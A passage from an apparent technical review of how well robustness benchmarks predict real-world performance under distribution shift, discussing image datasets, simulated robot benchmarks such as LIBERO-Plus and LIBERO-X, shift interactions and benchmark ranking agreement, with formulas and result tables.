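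The ranking of shift types comes mainly from dSprites and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, because the other datasets had too few suitable images for training sets of equal size. In Shapes3D, for example, the training set had 65 images for spurious correlation and 624 for low data drift. Comparing the two would have mixed the effect of the shift with the effect of having a tenth as much data.

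The study's main support for single-factor tests is its finding that methods which helped with one type of shift tended to help with the others. This was true even of methods designed for only one type.

However, general accuracy may explain much of the agreement. The augmentation methods also improved ResNet-18 when there was no shift between the training and test data. With training sets of between 49 and 1,600 images, almost any method that gets more out of the data is likely to help on every test. This doesn't matter to a developer who just wants the most accurate model, but it makes the agreement weaker evidence that robustness itself carries over from one shift to another.

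### From built shifts to real ones

The three real datasets test whether methods that do well on the controlled shifts also do well on real ones. The table gives average accuracy. The averages for controlled shifts mix single and combined shifts, so they can't show whether combined-shift tests predict real performance better than single-shift tests do.

| | Controlled data, no pre-training | Real data, no pre-training | Controlled data, pre-trained | Real data, pre-trained |
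|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 53.9% | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Plain ResNet-50 | 60.1% | 52.6% | 82.6% | 67.8% |
| Average of four augmentation methods | 69.8% | 51.2% | 83.7% | 68.3% |

Without pre-training, augmentation gained 7.4 points over Jeon and colleagues' ResNet-18 baseline on the controlled data but lost 2.7 on the real data. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet, it gained 2.2 points on the controlled data and 6.7 on the real data. Jeon and colleagues conclude that the controlled and real results agree. That is fair for the pre-trained networks, but without pre-training, a developer relying on the controlled data would have chosen methods that, on average, did worse than the baseline on the real data.

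Most of the loss comes from the tumour slides, where average accuracy fell from 82.8% to 74.2%. Accuracy fell by two points on the wildlife photographs and rose from 27.1% to 29.7% on the satellite images. These methods may be poorly suited to tumour slides, since Wiles and colleagues had also found random colour changes harmful on medical images of cells.

ResNet-18 may also be the wrong baseline for the real data. Jeon and colleagues report that they built all their methods on it, but on the wildlife photographs the augmentation methods all needed 11,640 MiB of memory, exactly as much as a plain ResNet-50, while ResNet-18 needed 3,274 MiB. If the augmented networks were ResNet-50s, augmentation lost only 1.4 points on real data without pre-training and gained only 0.5 with it. Both the harm and the benefit would then be smaller than they first appear. AutoAugment would still stand out among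 the pre-trained networks, with a gain of 2.5 points.

The choice of baseline doesn't affect how well the two kinds of data agree across methods. For the 20 methods that trained a network in the table of averages, accuracy on the controlled data correlates with accuracy on the real data at about 0.28 without pre-training and 0.49 with it. With only 20 methods, 0.28 is not clearly different from zero. Pre-training was the only change that reliably helped on both kinds of data, raising every method's average on each.

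Vision-language models showed the widest gap. Without further training, CLIP, GPT-4o and five others averaged 82.3% on the controlled data and 32.2% on the real data. Unfamiliar subject matter probably explains much of the gap. LLaVA-1.5, for example, correctly identified 4.6% of the wildlife photographs before further training on that collection and 91.1% afterward. Accuracy at telling squares from hearts under three simultaneous shifts is therefore poor evidence that a model can distinguish kinds of antelope.

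### What controlled combinations isolate

In all these experiments, the researchers knew exactly what had changed. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how road users will move, creates shifts by dividing up existing data. It explains that this keeps the format and quality of the recordings fixed, so the chosen shift is the only difference. Similarly, inverting and rotating the pictures together was as artificial as doing either alone, so a difference in realism can't explain the lower accuracy when the two were combined.

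Comparisons between synthetic and natural data can't show whether the effects of separate shifts add up. If the conservation group's model does well in synthetic fog and badly in the next valley, the group has no separate scores for the valley's light, vegetation and camera angle, so it can't predict their combined effect and compare that with the actual result. Li and colleagues, by contrast, could measure each cue's effect separately, calculate the expected drop in performance for both together, and find that the actual drop was more than twice as large. They could also see which cues a network relied on more after they suppressed another.

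### What depends on the choice of factors

This control also limits a test to the factors someone thought of. In the earlier experiment with eight redundant shortcuts, Alavi trained a network to ignore four of them. On images where the only misleading shortcuts were among the other four, accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 possible groups of such images and improved in none. The training would have looked successful on a benchmark that tested every combination of the first four shortcuts but none of the others. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* also warns that removing known shortcuts can push models towards unknown ones.

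Researchers also decide which factors occur together. Li and colleagues made the background and the object vary independently, and Jeon and colleagues gave every combination equal weight. In real conditions, some factors tend to occur together. Dusk, mist and an infrared flash may often appear in the same photograph, while bright sun and an infrared flash hardly ever do. Much of a test with all combinations in equal numbers therefore covers conditions the cameras will never encounter, and its average score can be a poor guide to performance in the conditions they will encounter.

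Even the order of two changes can matter. Mason and colleagues note that shrinking a picture and then blurring it imitates a distant object seen through poor eyesight, while the reverse order imitates an object that is itself blurry. They left scaling out of their experiment for this reason, and fixed the severity of each corruption to keep the number of tests manageable. Someone combining fog with motion blur would also have to choose an order, which requires some knowledge of cameras.

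The available labels limit the choice further. For the celebrity portraits, Jeon and colleagues varied hair colour, hair style and smiling because other attributes had too few examples. In an appendix, they used another network, DINOv2, instead of labels to sort the portraits into six clusters of similar images, and kept two clusters for testing. This shift doesn't depend on a list of attributes, but the clusters have no names, so a researcher who sees accuracy fall on the test clusters still has to work out what changed.

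## Robot tests with one and several changes

Simulated robots are well suited to testing the combination claim because a researcher can run the same scene with the camera moved, with the lighting changed, and with both, while keeping everything else the same. The robots in most of these tests run vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of an arm and gripper. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text, then train it on recorded robot demonstrations (more than 970,000 for OpenVLA, an openly available model), and finally on demonstrations of the tasks in the test.

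Small errors can do more harm in robotics than in image recognition, because a robot has to continue from wherever its last movement left it. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model Against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to the movements of the model π0. Noise of 2.5% of the maximum allowed value cut the model's success rate to 52.4%, and at 5% the model failed completely.

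The usual test is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) describes LIBERO's four suites. Spatial varies the layout, Object varies the objects, and Goal varies the task with the same objects and layout. Long combines all three in tasks with several stages.

Many models now succeed in more than 95% of LIBERO trials, but this is weak evidence of robustness. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) points out that a test task typically has the same instruction, scene and objects as a training task, with only slightly different starting positions.

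### Seven changes, one at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten trained models under seven kinds of change, applied separately. The table gives success rates in percent for five of them. "Pose" is the arm's starting position, and "noise" covers blur, fog and similar image corruptions.

| Model | No change | Camera | Pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
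|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

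The first four models score almost equally well on ordinary LIBERO, but their scores range from 4% to 60% when the camera is moved. Across all ten models, moving the camera lowered scores by an average of 62 points, and changing the starting pose lowered them by 60. These single changes were enough to show that the ordinary scores overstate what the models can do.

In finer tests, several models did well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target object was somewhere new, which suggests they had partly memorised where to reach. Poor lighting did little harm to some models because they also had a camera on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues blacked out every camera, success fell to nearly zero, but when they blacked out only the main camera, three models still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of trials. A model like this could still work after losing either one of its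 views but fail after losing both, much as the invented deer detector failed in fog at dusk.

### A good score for the wrong reason

Rewording the instructions seemed to do little harm. It lowered the ten models' scores by 25 points on average, less than any other change except a new background, and lowered OpenVLA-OFT's by only 15.6. Some rewordings were fairly extreme, such as calling a plate "the flat surface used for holding food". These results might suggest that the models understand language well.

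Fei and colleagues checked this by deleting the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite without it. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the butter instead of the alphabet soup, success rates fell almost to zero because the robot usually still fetched the original object. It had learned which movements went with which scene, so the wording hardly mattered. This is the false stability described earlier as one of four ways a score can be inflated.

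The results by suite also suggest that OpenVLA-OFT's overall score of 79.5% for reworded instructions is a poor guide to how well the model follows them. On the final set of LIBERO-Plus tasks, it completed 99.0% of the reworded Object tasks but only 53.2% of the reworded Goal tasks. In the Goal suite the scene doesn't reveal the task, so the robot needs the instruction. This is hard to reconcile with Fei and colleagues' report that deleting the instruction did serious damage only on the Long suite, but either way the overall score hides the gap between the Object and Goal suites.

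A combined test would not have solved this problem. If a robot ignores its instructions, rewording them and moving the camera at the same time will hurt its performance about as much as moving the camera alone. *APT* (2026) notes that all seven changes in LIBERO-Plus leave the task the same, so it also uses LIBERO-PRO, which includes a test that names a different object in the instruction.

### Measuring the interaction between two changes

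Fei and colleagues also applied changes in pairs and measured how far the two interacted. Suppose a researcher runs equal numbers of trials with no change, with only the first change, with only the second and with both, then sets aside the failures. If the changes don't interact, a successful trial that had the first change is no more or less likely than any other successful trial to have had the second. The measure is the covariance of the two changes among successful trials:

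$$\Delta = P(D_1{=}1, D_2{=}1 \mid Y{=}1) - P(D_1{=}1 \mid Y{=}1)\,P(D_2{=}1 \mid Y{=}1)$$

Here $D_1$ and $D_2$ equal 1 when the first and second changes are present, and $Y$ equals 1 when the trial succeeds.

The formula is easier to understand in terms of success rates. Let $s_{00}$ be the rate with no change, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one change, $s_{11}$ the rate with both, and $S$ the sum of the four. Among successful trials, a share $s_{11}/S$ had both changes, $(s_{10}+s_{11})/S$ had the first and $(s_{01}+s_{11})/S$ had the second. So

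$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}}{S} - \frac{(s_{10}+s_{11})(s_{01}+s_{11})}{S^2} = \frac{s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}}{S^2},$$

because every other term cancels when the first fraction is put over $S^2$. The covariance is zero when $s_{11} = s_{10}s_{01}/s_{00}$, which is the multiplication rule from the fog-at-dusk example. It is negative when the joint rate is lower than that rule predicts.

In that example the separate rates were 95%, 80% and 70%, for which the rule predicts a joint rate of about 59%. If the measured joint rate were 45%, the covariance would be

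$$\Delta = \frac{0.45 \times 0.95 - 0.80 \times 0.70}{(0.95+0.80+0.70+0.45)^2} = \frac{-0.1325}{8.41} \approx -0.016.$$

### What fifteen pairs showed

Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each of six changes and each of the 15 possible pairs. They left out rewording because the model's scores on it could be deceptive. The single-change rates differ somewhat from those above because this was a separate experiment. The table shows five of the pairs, with all figures in percent. The predictions assume the model's 97.1% success rate without changes in the main experiment, an assumption that closely reproduces several of the paper's test statistics.

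| Pair of changes | First alone | Second alone | Both, measured | Multiplication rule | Subtraction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 85.8 | 57.3 | 37.7 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| Background and noise | 85.8 | 71.5 | 51.1 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| Layout and light | 71.8 | 82.1 | 57.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| Pose and noise | 39.1 | 71.5 | 22.2 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Camera and pose | 57.3 | 39.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | below 0 |

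All 15 joint success rates were lower than the multiplication rule predicts, by an average of 6.6 points. This holds even if we assume that the model never fails without a change, which gives the lowest possible predictions. By Fei and colleagues' test, 12 of the 15 interactions were statistically significant.

They go too far in concluding that generalisation is "intrinsically non-decomposable", meaning that it can't be broken down into robustness to separate changes. Only seven of the 15 pairs did worse than the subtraction rule predicted, while eight did better. The multiplication rule's predictions also correlate with the measured joint rates at about 0.98, and they put the pairs in nearly the right order. For this model, the single-change tests were a good guide to which pairs would be hardest, but they made every pair look somewhat easier than it was.

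Two pairs of changes provide stronger evidence that combining changes causes new failures. The model succeeded in 85.8% of trials with a new background and 57.3% with a moved camera. If both tests used the same scenes, the model must have succeeded under each change separately in at least 43% of them, even if no scene failed both tests. With both changes together, it succeeded in only 37.7%. So in at least 5% of the scenes, it must have succeeded with each change alone but failed with both. The same calculation gives at least 6% for background and noise.

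The size of the covariance is harder to interpret than its sign. The covariance is about −0.012 for pose and noise and −0.013 for background and noise, yet the joint rates were 6.6 and 12.1 points below the prediction. Dividing by $S^2$ makes the same shortfall in points count for more when success rates are low. Reporting the predicted and measured rates is a better way to show how many extra failures to expect.

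### Comparing each starting position with itself

Success rates alone usually can't show whether a robot failed the combined test because of weaknesses already visible in the separate tests, so Sawada and Kasahara followed individual starting positions through both kinds of test. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, has 400 test cases at each of three severities. Each case runs under six changes separately, then under all six at once with the same settings.

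Let $S_{\text{indep}}$ be the product of the six separate success rates, $S_{\text{conj}}$ the share of cases that succeed under every change separately, and $S_{\text{sim}}$ the success rate when all six occur together. Then

$$S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{indep}} = (S_{\text{conj}} - S_{\text{indep}}) + (S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{conj}}).$$

The first bracket shows how much the separate failures tend to occur in the same cases. The second shows the net effect of applying the changes together.

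That net effect can hide many switches in both directions. Some cases succeeded under each change separately but failed under all six together, while others failed under at least one change but succeeded under all six together. Across six models, up to 34.5% of cases switched in one direction or the other, and as many as 29.0% switched even where the two directions nearly cancelled out. For the model VLA-JEPA at the mildest severity, 75% of the failures under the combined changes were in cases that had succeeded under every change separately.

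Some of this may be luck. Sawada and Kasahara reran the models that act partly at random and got similar rates of switching. But chance successes and failures would also produce similar rates each time, even if different cases switched.

### Adding changes level by level

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LIBERO-X*, a benchmark from 2026, criticise earlier robot tests, including LIBERO-Plus, for mostly varying factors independently. This is fair as a description of the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, although its creators did test pairs on one model. LIBERO-X instead has five levels, and each level keeps the changes from the ones before it:

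- Level 1: small changes in object positions
- Level 2: larger changes in object positions
- Level 3: rearranged scenes, with some objects swapped and irrelevant ones added
- Level 4: new colours, textures and sizes, unfamiliar target objects, and similar-looking distractors
- Level 5: reworded instructions

Wang and colleagues trained five models on 2,520 new demonstrations of 600 tasks, then measured their success rates (in percent) at each level.

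| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 65.2 | 53.2 | 36.0 | 24.1 | 18.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 43.3 | 32.9 | 18.7 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| X-VLA | 30.1 | 22.6 | 10.3 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| π0 | 29.4 | 21.9 | 11.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 29.0 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| Average | 39.4 | 29.6 | 17.0 | 11.5 | 8.2 |

The largest part of the gap between these scores and LIBERO's 95% was already there at Level 1, where the average was 39.4% and only the positions differ slightly from training. Combining changes therefore explains little of it. The tasks themselves are harder, with only about four demonstrations each on average and a time limit of 1.1 times the average human time.

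Cumulative levels don't show whether changes interact, because success would fall from level to level even if each new change did only as much harm as it does alone. To measure interaction, Wang and colleagues would also have to test each new change without the earlier ones. For example, π0.5 fell from 24.1% to 18.0% when they added reworded instructions at Level 5. If rewording alone would reduce its Level 1 score from 65.2% to about 49%, the multiplication rule predicts this fall without any interaction. If rewording alone would reduce that score only to 60%, the rule predicts about 22% at Level 5, and the lower result of 18.0% would mean that the changes interact. LIBERO-X doesn't include these separate tests, so its results fit either explanation.

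The order of the levels also affects how harmful each change appears. Rewording, at Level 5, lowered the average by 3.3 points, which Wang and colleagues call modest, while the larger movements at Level 2 lowered it by 9.8. But few successes remained before Level 5, and rewording removed 28% of them, slightly more than the 25% removed at Level 2.

Some levels also include several kinds of change that differ greatly in difficulty. At Level 4, π0.5 succeeded in 28.9% of tasks with similar-looking distractors but only 7.2% of those with unfamiliar target objects. Much of the decline at that level may therefore come from the unfamiliar objects.

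*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces LIBERO-Gen, a benchmark with a different hierarchy: familiar conditions, new combinations and new domains. The best model, π0.5, scored 64.0% on new spatial combinations but only 21.2% on new task combinations. This gap is a reason to report what a test combines as well as how many things it combines.

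### Improvements under mixed changes

Guo and colleagues' method, RobustVLA, kept its advantage in one case where changes occurred together, although a method that improves robustness to single changes might lose its advantage under those conditions. RobustVLA trains a model to produce similar movements when its inputs vary and to tolerate errors in those movements. Across 17 changes applied one at a time, it raised π0's average success rate by 14.0 percentage points, from 62.6% to 76.6%.

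The researchers then applied two randomly drawn changes at once, one to the model's inputs and the other to its movements. RobustVLA's advantage over π0 was 14.5 points. Its advantage over BYOVLA, a method that repaints distracting parts of the camera image, was 12.6 points with single changes and 10.4 with two at once. A developer who chose RobustVLA for its single-change scores would have got most or all of the expected benefit.

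This is good evidence for single-factor tests, but it comes from one type of pair, a change to the camera image combined with a change to the arm's movements. These changes affect different parts of the system, so they may interfere with each other less than a new background and a moved camera do.

The same experiments also show that a method's measured robustness depends on which single changes a benchmark includes. BYOVLA improved success under visual corruptions by an average of 4.0 points but made no measurable difference under non-visual changes. Training π0 on randomly chosen input changes raised success with dead pixels from 20.8% to 54.5%, but lowered success with irrelevant objects from 93.1% to 80.8% and with confusing prompts from 79.2% to 56.7%.

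The improvement from training on LIBERO-Plus data is harder to assess. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 altered demonstrations. Its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training camera angles differed from the test angles by 5°, so the camera score mainly measures robustness to viewpoints close to those in training. The extra training did not vary the starting pose, and the score on that test rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

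Wang and colleagues tested a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on this data. It scored just 0.9% on Level 1 of LIBERO-X and zero on Level 5. They attribute the low scores to a lack of variety in the demonstrations, because LIBERO-Plus alters the scenes but reuses LIBERO's recorded movements. But the model they compared it with had trained on LIBERO-X's own demonstrations, which gave it practice on similar tasks and scenes. The result shows that altered copies of old demonstrations don't teach a robot new tasks, but not that robustness to single changes disappears when the changes are combined.

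### Simulated robots and real ones

These results all come from simulators, so they don't settle the realism claim. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Krishna and colleagues (2024) compared similar changes in simulation and on a real robot arm. They tested five models on 20 simulated tasks, with 14 kinds of change to things like colour, size, lighting, friction and camera position. For four of the tasks, they 3D-printed the simulated objects and reproduced the changes using other object colours and sizes, different table mats and wallpapers, a colour-changing spotlight and a repositioned camera.

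The simulated results accounted for about 61% of the variation in the real results ($R^2$ = 0.614). This considerably supports using simulation to test the same task under the same change. It is less informative about an unfamiliar kitchen, because the researchers built the real scenes to match the simulation. As with the image benchmarks, the correlation also doesn't show what share of an improvement in simulation carries over to real robots.

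In simulation, single changes reduced success by 30 to 50%, and several together reduced it by more than 75%. The larger loss is not by itself evidence that the changes interact. If three changes each independently removed 40% of successes, $0.6^3$, or about 22%, would remain, a loss of 78%.

*Colosseum V2* (Morgan, Oh and colleagues, 2026), the successor to this benchmark, has 28 tasks, some for two-armed robots, and 19 kinds of change. It again reports strong correlations between simulated and real results. It also has a condition that applies all the changes at once, and language tests that remove the instruction or replace it with random words or another task's instruction. A robot that keeps completing the original task in these three language tests is ignoring its instructions. ACT models, an older type, were largely unaffected by the language changes but coped worse than π0.5 with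 visual ones. *REALM* (2025), which tests three models under 15 kinds of change in a simulation matched to a real robot, also reports a high correlation.

A small test on a real robot gave a less encouraging result. In the supplement to the version of *LIBERO-Plus* (2026) published at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Fei and colleagues had a robot pick up cookies under six of their seven changes. Success fell from 66.7% without a change to 26.7% with either a new background or a moved camera, although a new background had been the mildest change for OpenVLA-OFT in simulation. A new starting pose, the most harmful change in simulation, left success at 40.0%. Fei and colleagues attribute this mild effect to varied training data. However, the scores at each severity move in steps of 20 points, which suggests only five trials per setting, so much of the disagreement with simulation could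 be chance.

Simulation can also understate progress. Guo and colleagues tested RobustVLA on a real arm with four tasks and 25 demonstrations for each, changing lighting, motor control, spoken instructions or camera images one at a time. RobustVLA beat π0 by 65.6 points on the arm, compared with 14.0 in simulation. The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. On the one task tested with more data, increasing the demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised π0's success under these changes from 37.5% to 65.0%, but RobustVLA's only from 92.5% to 95.0%. RobustVLA's lead therefore shrank from 55 points to 30.

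## Whether benchmarks agree on which methods are better

A conservation group that picks a training method because it came first on one robustness benchmark assumes that the method would also do well on others. If two benchmarks measure the same general robustness, they should rank methods similarly. Researchers can check this by scoring the same methods on several benchmarks, synthetic or natural, and comparing the rankings.

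Here too, general ability can make benchmarks agree, so *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) removes its influence before comparing language models' scores on different shifted tests, much as Taori and colleagues did for images. Chance makes benchmarks disagree, because retraining a network from a different random start changes its score. Even results from repeated training runs on the same benchmark won't agree perfectly.

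### Benchmarks for spurious correlations

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared published scores on tests of whether models rely on shortcuts. The best-known test, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. The score is worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

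Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a large set of photographs sorted by setting. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++. The methods' scores varied by similar amounts on these two tests, which rules out the explanation that one had become too easy to separate them. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement among the natural datasets in WILDS, so artificial images can't be the whole explanation.

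Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, though. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, LISA rather than DFR came first on Waterbirds. If the top method can change from one set of experiments to the next, a single winner's lower rank on another benchmark is weak evidence that the benchmarks disagree.

They propose three requirements for a valid benchmark of this kind:

- *ERM failure:* ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, must produce a model that does clearly worse on some groups than on others.
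- *Discriminative power:* different methods must get different scores.
- *Convergent validity:* the benchmark must agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar problem.

The third requirement needs a measure of similarity. Bell and colleagues use the difficulty that the shortcut adds to the task:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group labels} \mid \text{ordinary model})}$$

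The reweighted model is the same network trained with extra weight on rare groups, which discourages it from using the shortcut. A high $K$ means this training greatly improves performance on the worst group, so the shortcut is a large part of what makes the task hard. Each benchmark's convergent validity score is based on how quickly its agreement with the other benchmarks fell as the difference in $K$ grew, with a steeper fall giving a higher score.

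| Benchmark | $K$ | Spread across groups, ordinary training | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
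| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only convergent validity. Bell and colleagues built Animals vs. Plants as a control with no usable shortcut. Its groups are photographs from Asia and Europe, and a model can hardly tell the continents apart. They don't blame MultiNLI's creators, who designed it for another purpose. The pass marks are a matter of judgement, since a spread across methods of 3.0 points passes and one of 2.2 fails.

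Waterbirds has the highest convergent validity in the table even though its images are composites. Its score is raised somewhat by agreement with Citybirds, a near-copy with urban and rural backgrounds that Bell and colleagues made as another check. The two have the same $K$ and should agree. But these results give no evidence that pasting birds onto backgrounds made the benchmark less valid than those with real portraits or X-rays.

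The disagreement also matters less in practice than the rankings suggest. Bell and colleagues compared ways of choosing a method for a new dataset. Averaging over only the valid benchmarks, instead of all of them, changed which method was chosen and raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across nine datasets. Using the single benchmark with the closest $K$ raised it by about 0.3 points across eight. Four methods that rebalance the training data or its weighting (CRT, ReWeight, ReSample and GroupDRO) did consistently well, so a developer who chose one of them would seldom go badly wrong, whichever benchmark they had relied on.

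### New combinations of familiar words

Language researchers have a similar problem with tests of compositional generalisation, the ability to understand familiar words and structures in new combinations. In one such test, SCAN, a model translates commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a sequence of actions. One version shows the model "jump" only as a one-word command during training, then tests it on longer commands that contain the word.

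*The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) compared six modelling approaches on 18 splits of four datasets. A split is a way of dividing a dataset into training and test examples. Programs generated SCAN and COGS from rules, while people wrote GeoQuery and Spider, which contain questions for a model to turn into database queries.

For each pair of splits, they measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$. If the two splits put $C$ pairs of approaches in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then, without ties,

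$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}.$$

The average $\tau$ between different splits was 0.22, which means that two splits ordered a typical pair of approaches the same way about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Repeated runs on the same split had an average $\tau$ of 0.76, or about 88%. Sun and colleagues therefore set the threshold for high agreement at 0.7, below the 0.8 used in earlier work, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits met it. Many of the highest values were between a compositional split and an ordinary random one, which suggests that some of the limited agreement reflects the approaches' general ability.

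Results could differ greatly between benchmarks. The pretrained models T5 and BART scored 82.9% and 78.6% on the COGS test of new combinations, but 95.0% and 0.4% on the "jump" test in SCAN.

Human-written splits agreed with one another better (0.54) than synthetic ones did (0.22), and agreement between the two types was lowest (0.19). This is some evidence for the realism claim, but the gap may have other causes. Eight of the ten synthetic splits come from SCAN, and on five of those the six approaches averaged less than 9% accuracy, so their order there is largely luck. The two human-written datasets also involve similar tasks, which may raise their agreement. Comparing splits of the same dataset doesn't explain the gap, because such pairs are more common among the synthetic splits (29 of 45) than among the human-written ones (12 of 28). COGS, although synthetic, had the highest average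 agreement with the other datasets (0.36), so a program-generated test can predict results elsewhere fairly well.

The rankings also cover only six approaches. Two random orderings of six items will often have a $\tau$ of at least 0.35 or at most −0.35, so the averages are more reliable than the result for any single pair. More generally, Sun and colleagues found that splits from the same data source agreed better than splits that tested the same kind of recombination. The data a benchmark uses may therefore be a better guide to its rankings than the ability it is said to test.

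### Whether anything beats ordinary training

Benchmarks can also disagree because the differences between methods are too small to rank. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, examined methods for domain generalisation, in which a model trains on data from several sources and is tested on a new one. One of their seven datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a model might train on the first three and be tested on the sketches. They compared nine algorithms, and later fourteen, using the same procedure. Carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as any of the specialised algorithms. In the published version, its average across datasets was higher than the average of the best previously reported results for each dataset.

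Much depends on how researchers choose a method's settings, such as how strongly to penalise differences between sources. They can pick the settings that work best on the training sources, on a training source they have held back, or on the test source itself. The last option uses information that nobody has when deploying a model in a new place. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a domain generalisation algorithm is incomplete without a rule for choosing settings. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the earlier reported gains to inconsistent evaluation. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that even the standardised procedure may leak information about the test data.

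Wiles and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion after training over 85,000 models with 19 methods. They found clear progress over ordinary training, mainly from pretraining and data augmentation, which often gave large gains. But the best method varied with the dataset and the type of shift.

The two results use different baselines, which helps reconcile them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz started their image networks from ImageNet weights and applied standard augmentation to all of them, so their baseline already included the improvements that Wiles and colleagues found most useful. On this reading, broad improvements to training have helped, while algorithms designed specifically for new sources have added little. That fits Jeon and colleagues' finding that gains tend to carry over between types of shift. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues raise the possibility that stronger pretraining also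 explains the much better scores of more recent methods.

### Two kinds of shift

Ye, Li and colleagues, in *OoD-Bench* (2022), suggest another reason why specialised methods seem no better than ordinary training: each may help with one kind of shift and hurt with another. They distinguish two kinds. In a diversity shift, the test data contain features that the training data lack, or the reverse. In a correlation shift, a feature occurs in both but goes with different labels. If $p$ describes the training data and $q$ the test data, then

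$$D_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_S |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\text{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_T \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

where $z$ is a feature that doesn't determine the label $y$, $S$ is the set of values found in only one of the two datasets, and $T$ the set found in both. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose the conservation group's training photographs show deer and boar equally often. Half of the photographs have grass in the background and half have rock. Deer make up 90% of the animals on grass and 10% of those on rock. In the next valley, 40% of the photographs have grass, 40% rock and 20% snow, and the two animals are equally common on each background. Only snow is new, so the diversity shift is ½ × 0.2 = 0.1. On both grass and rock, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.4, for a total of 0.8 per background. The correlation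 shift is therefore ½ × 2 × √(0.5 × 0.4) × 0.8, or about 0.36.

Real photographs don't come with a list of such features, so Ye and colleagues trained a network to tell training images from test images and used the features it learned. Most existing benchmarks had mainly one kind of shift. Wildlife photographs from new camera locations (Terra Incognita) and tumour slides from new hospitals (Camelyon17) had mainly diversity shift. Correlation shift dominated in a modified CelebA, in NICO (photographs of animals and vehicles) and in Colored MNIST, where handwritten digits are red or green and the link between colour and label reverses in the test. ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2 had some of each.

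They then tested 15 specialised methods. Three beat ordinary training on the diversity datasets and two beat it on the correlation datasets, but none beat it on both. The table shows those five and IRM, which looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training source. Its figures are percentage points above or below ordinary training.

| Method | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
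|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +1.3 | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 | −1.3 | +2.2 |
| MMD | +0.2 | +0.5 | −4.3 | +0.2 | +20.8 | −1.2 | −3.2 |
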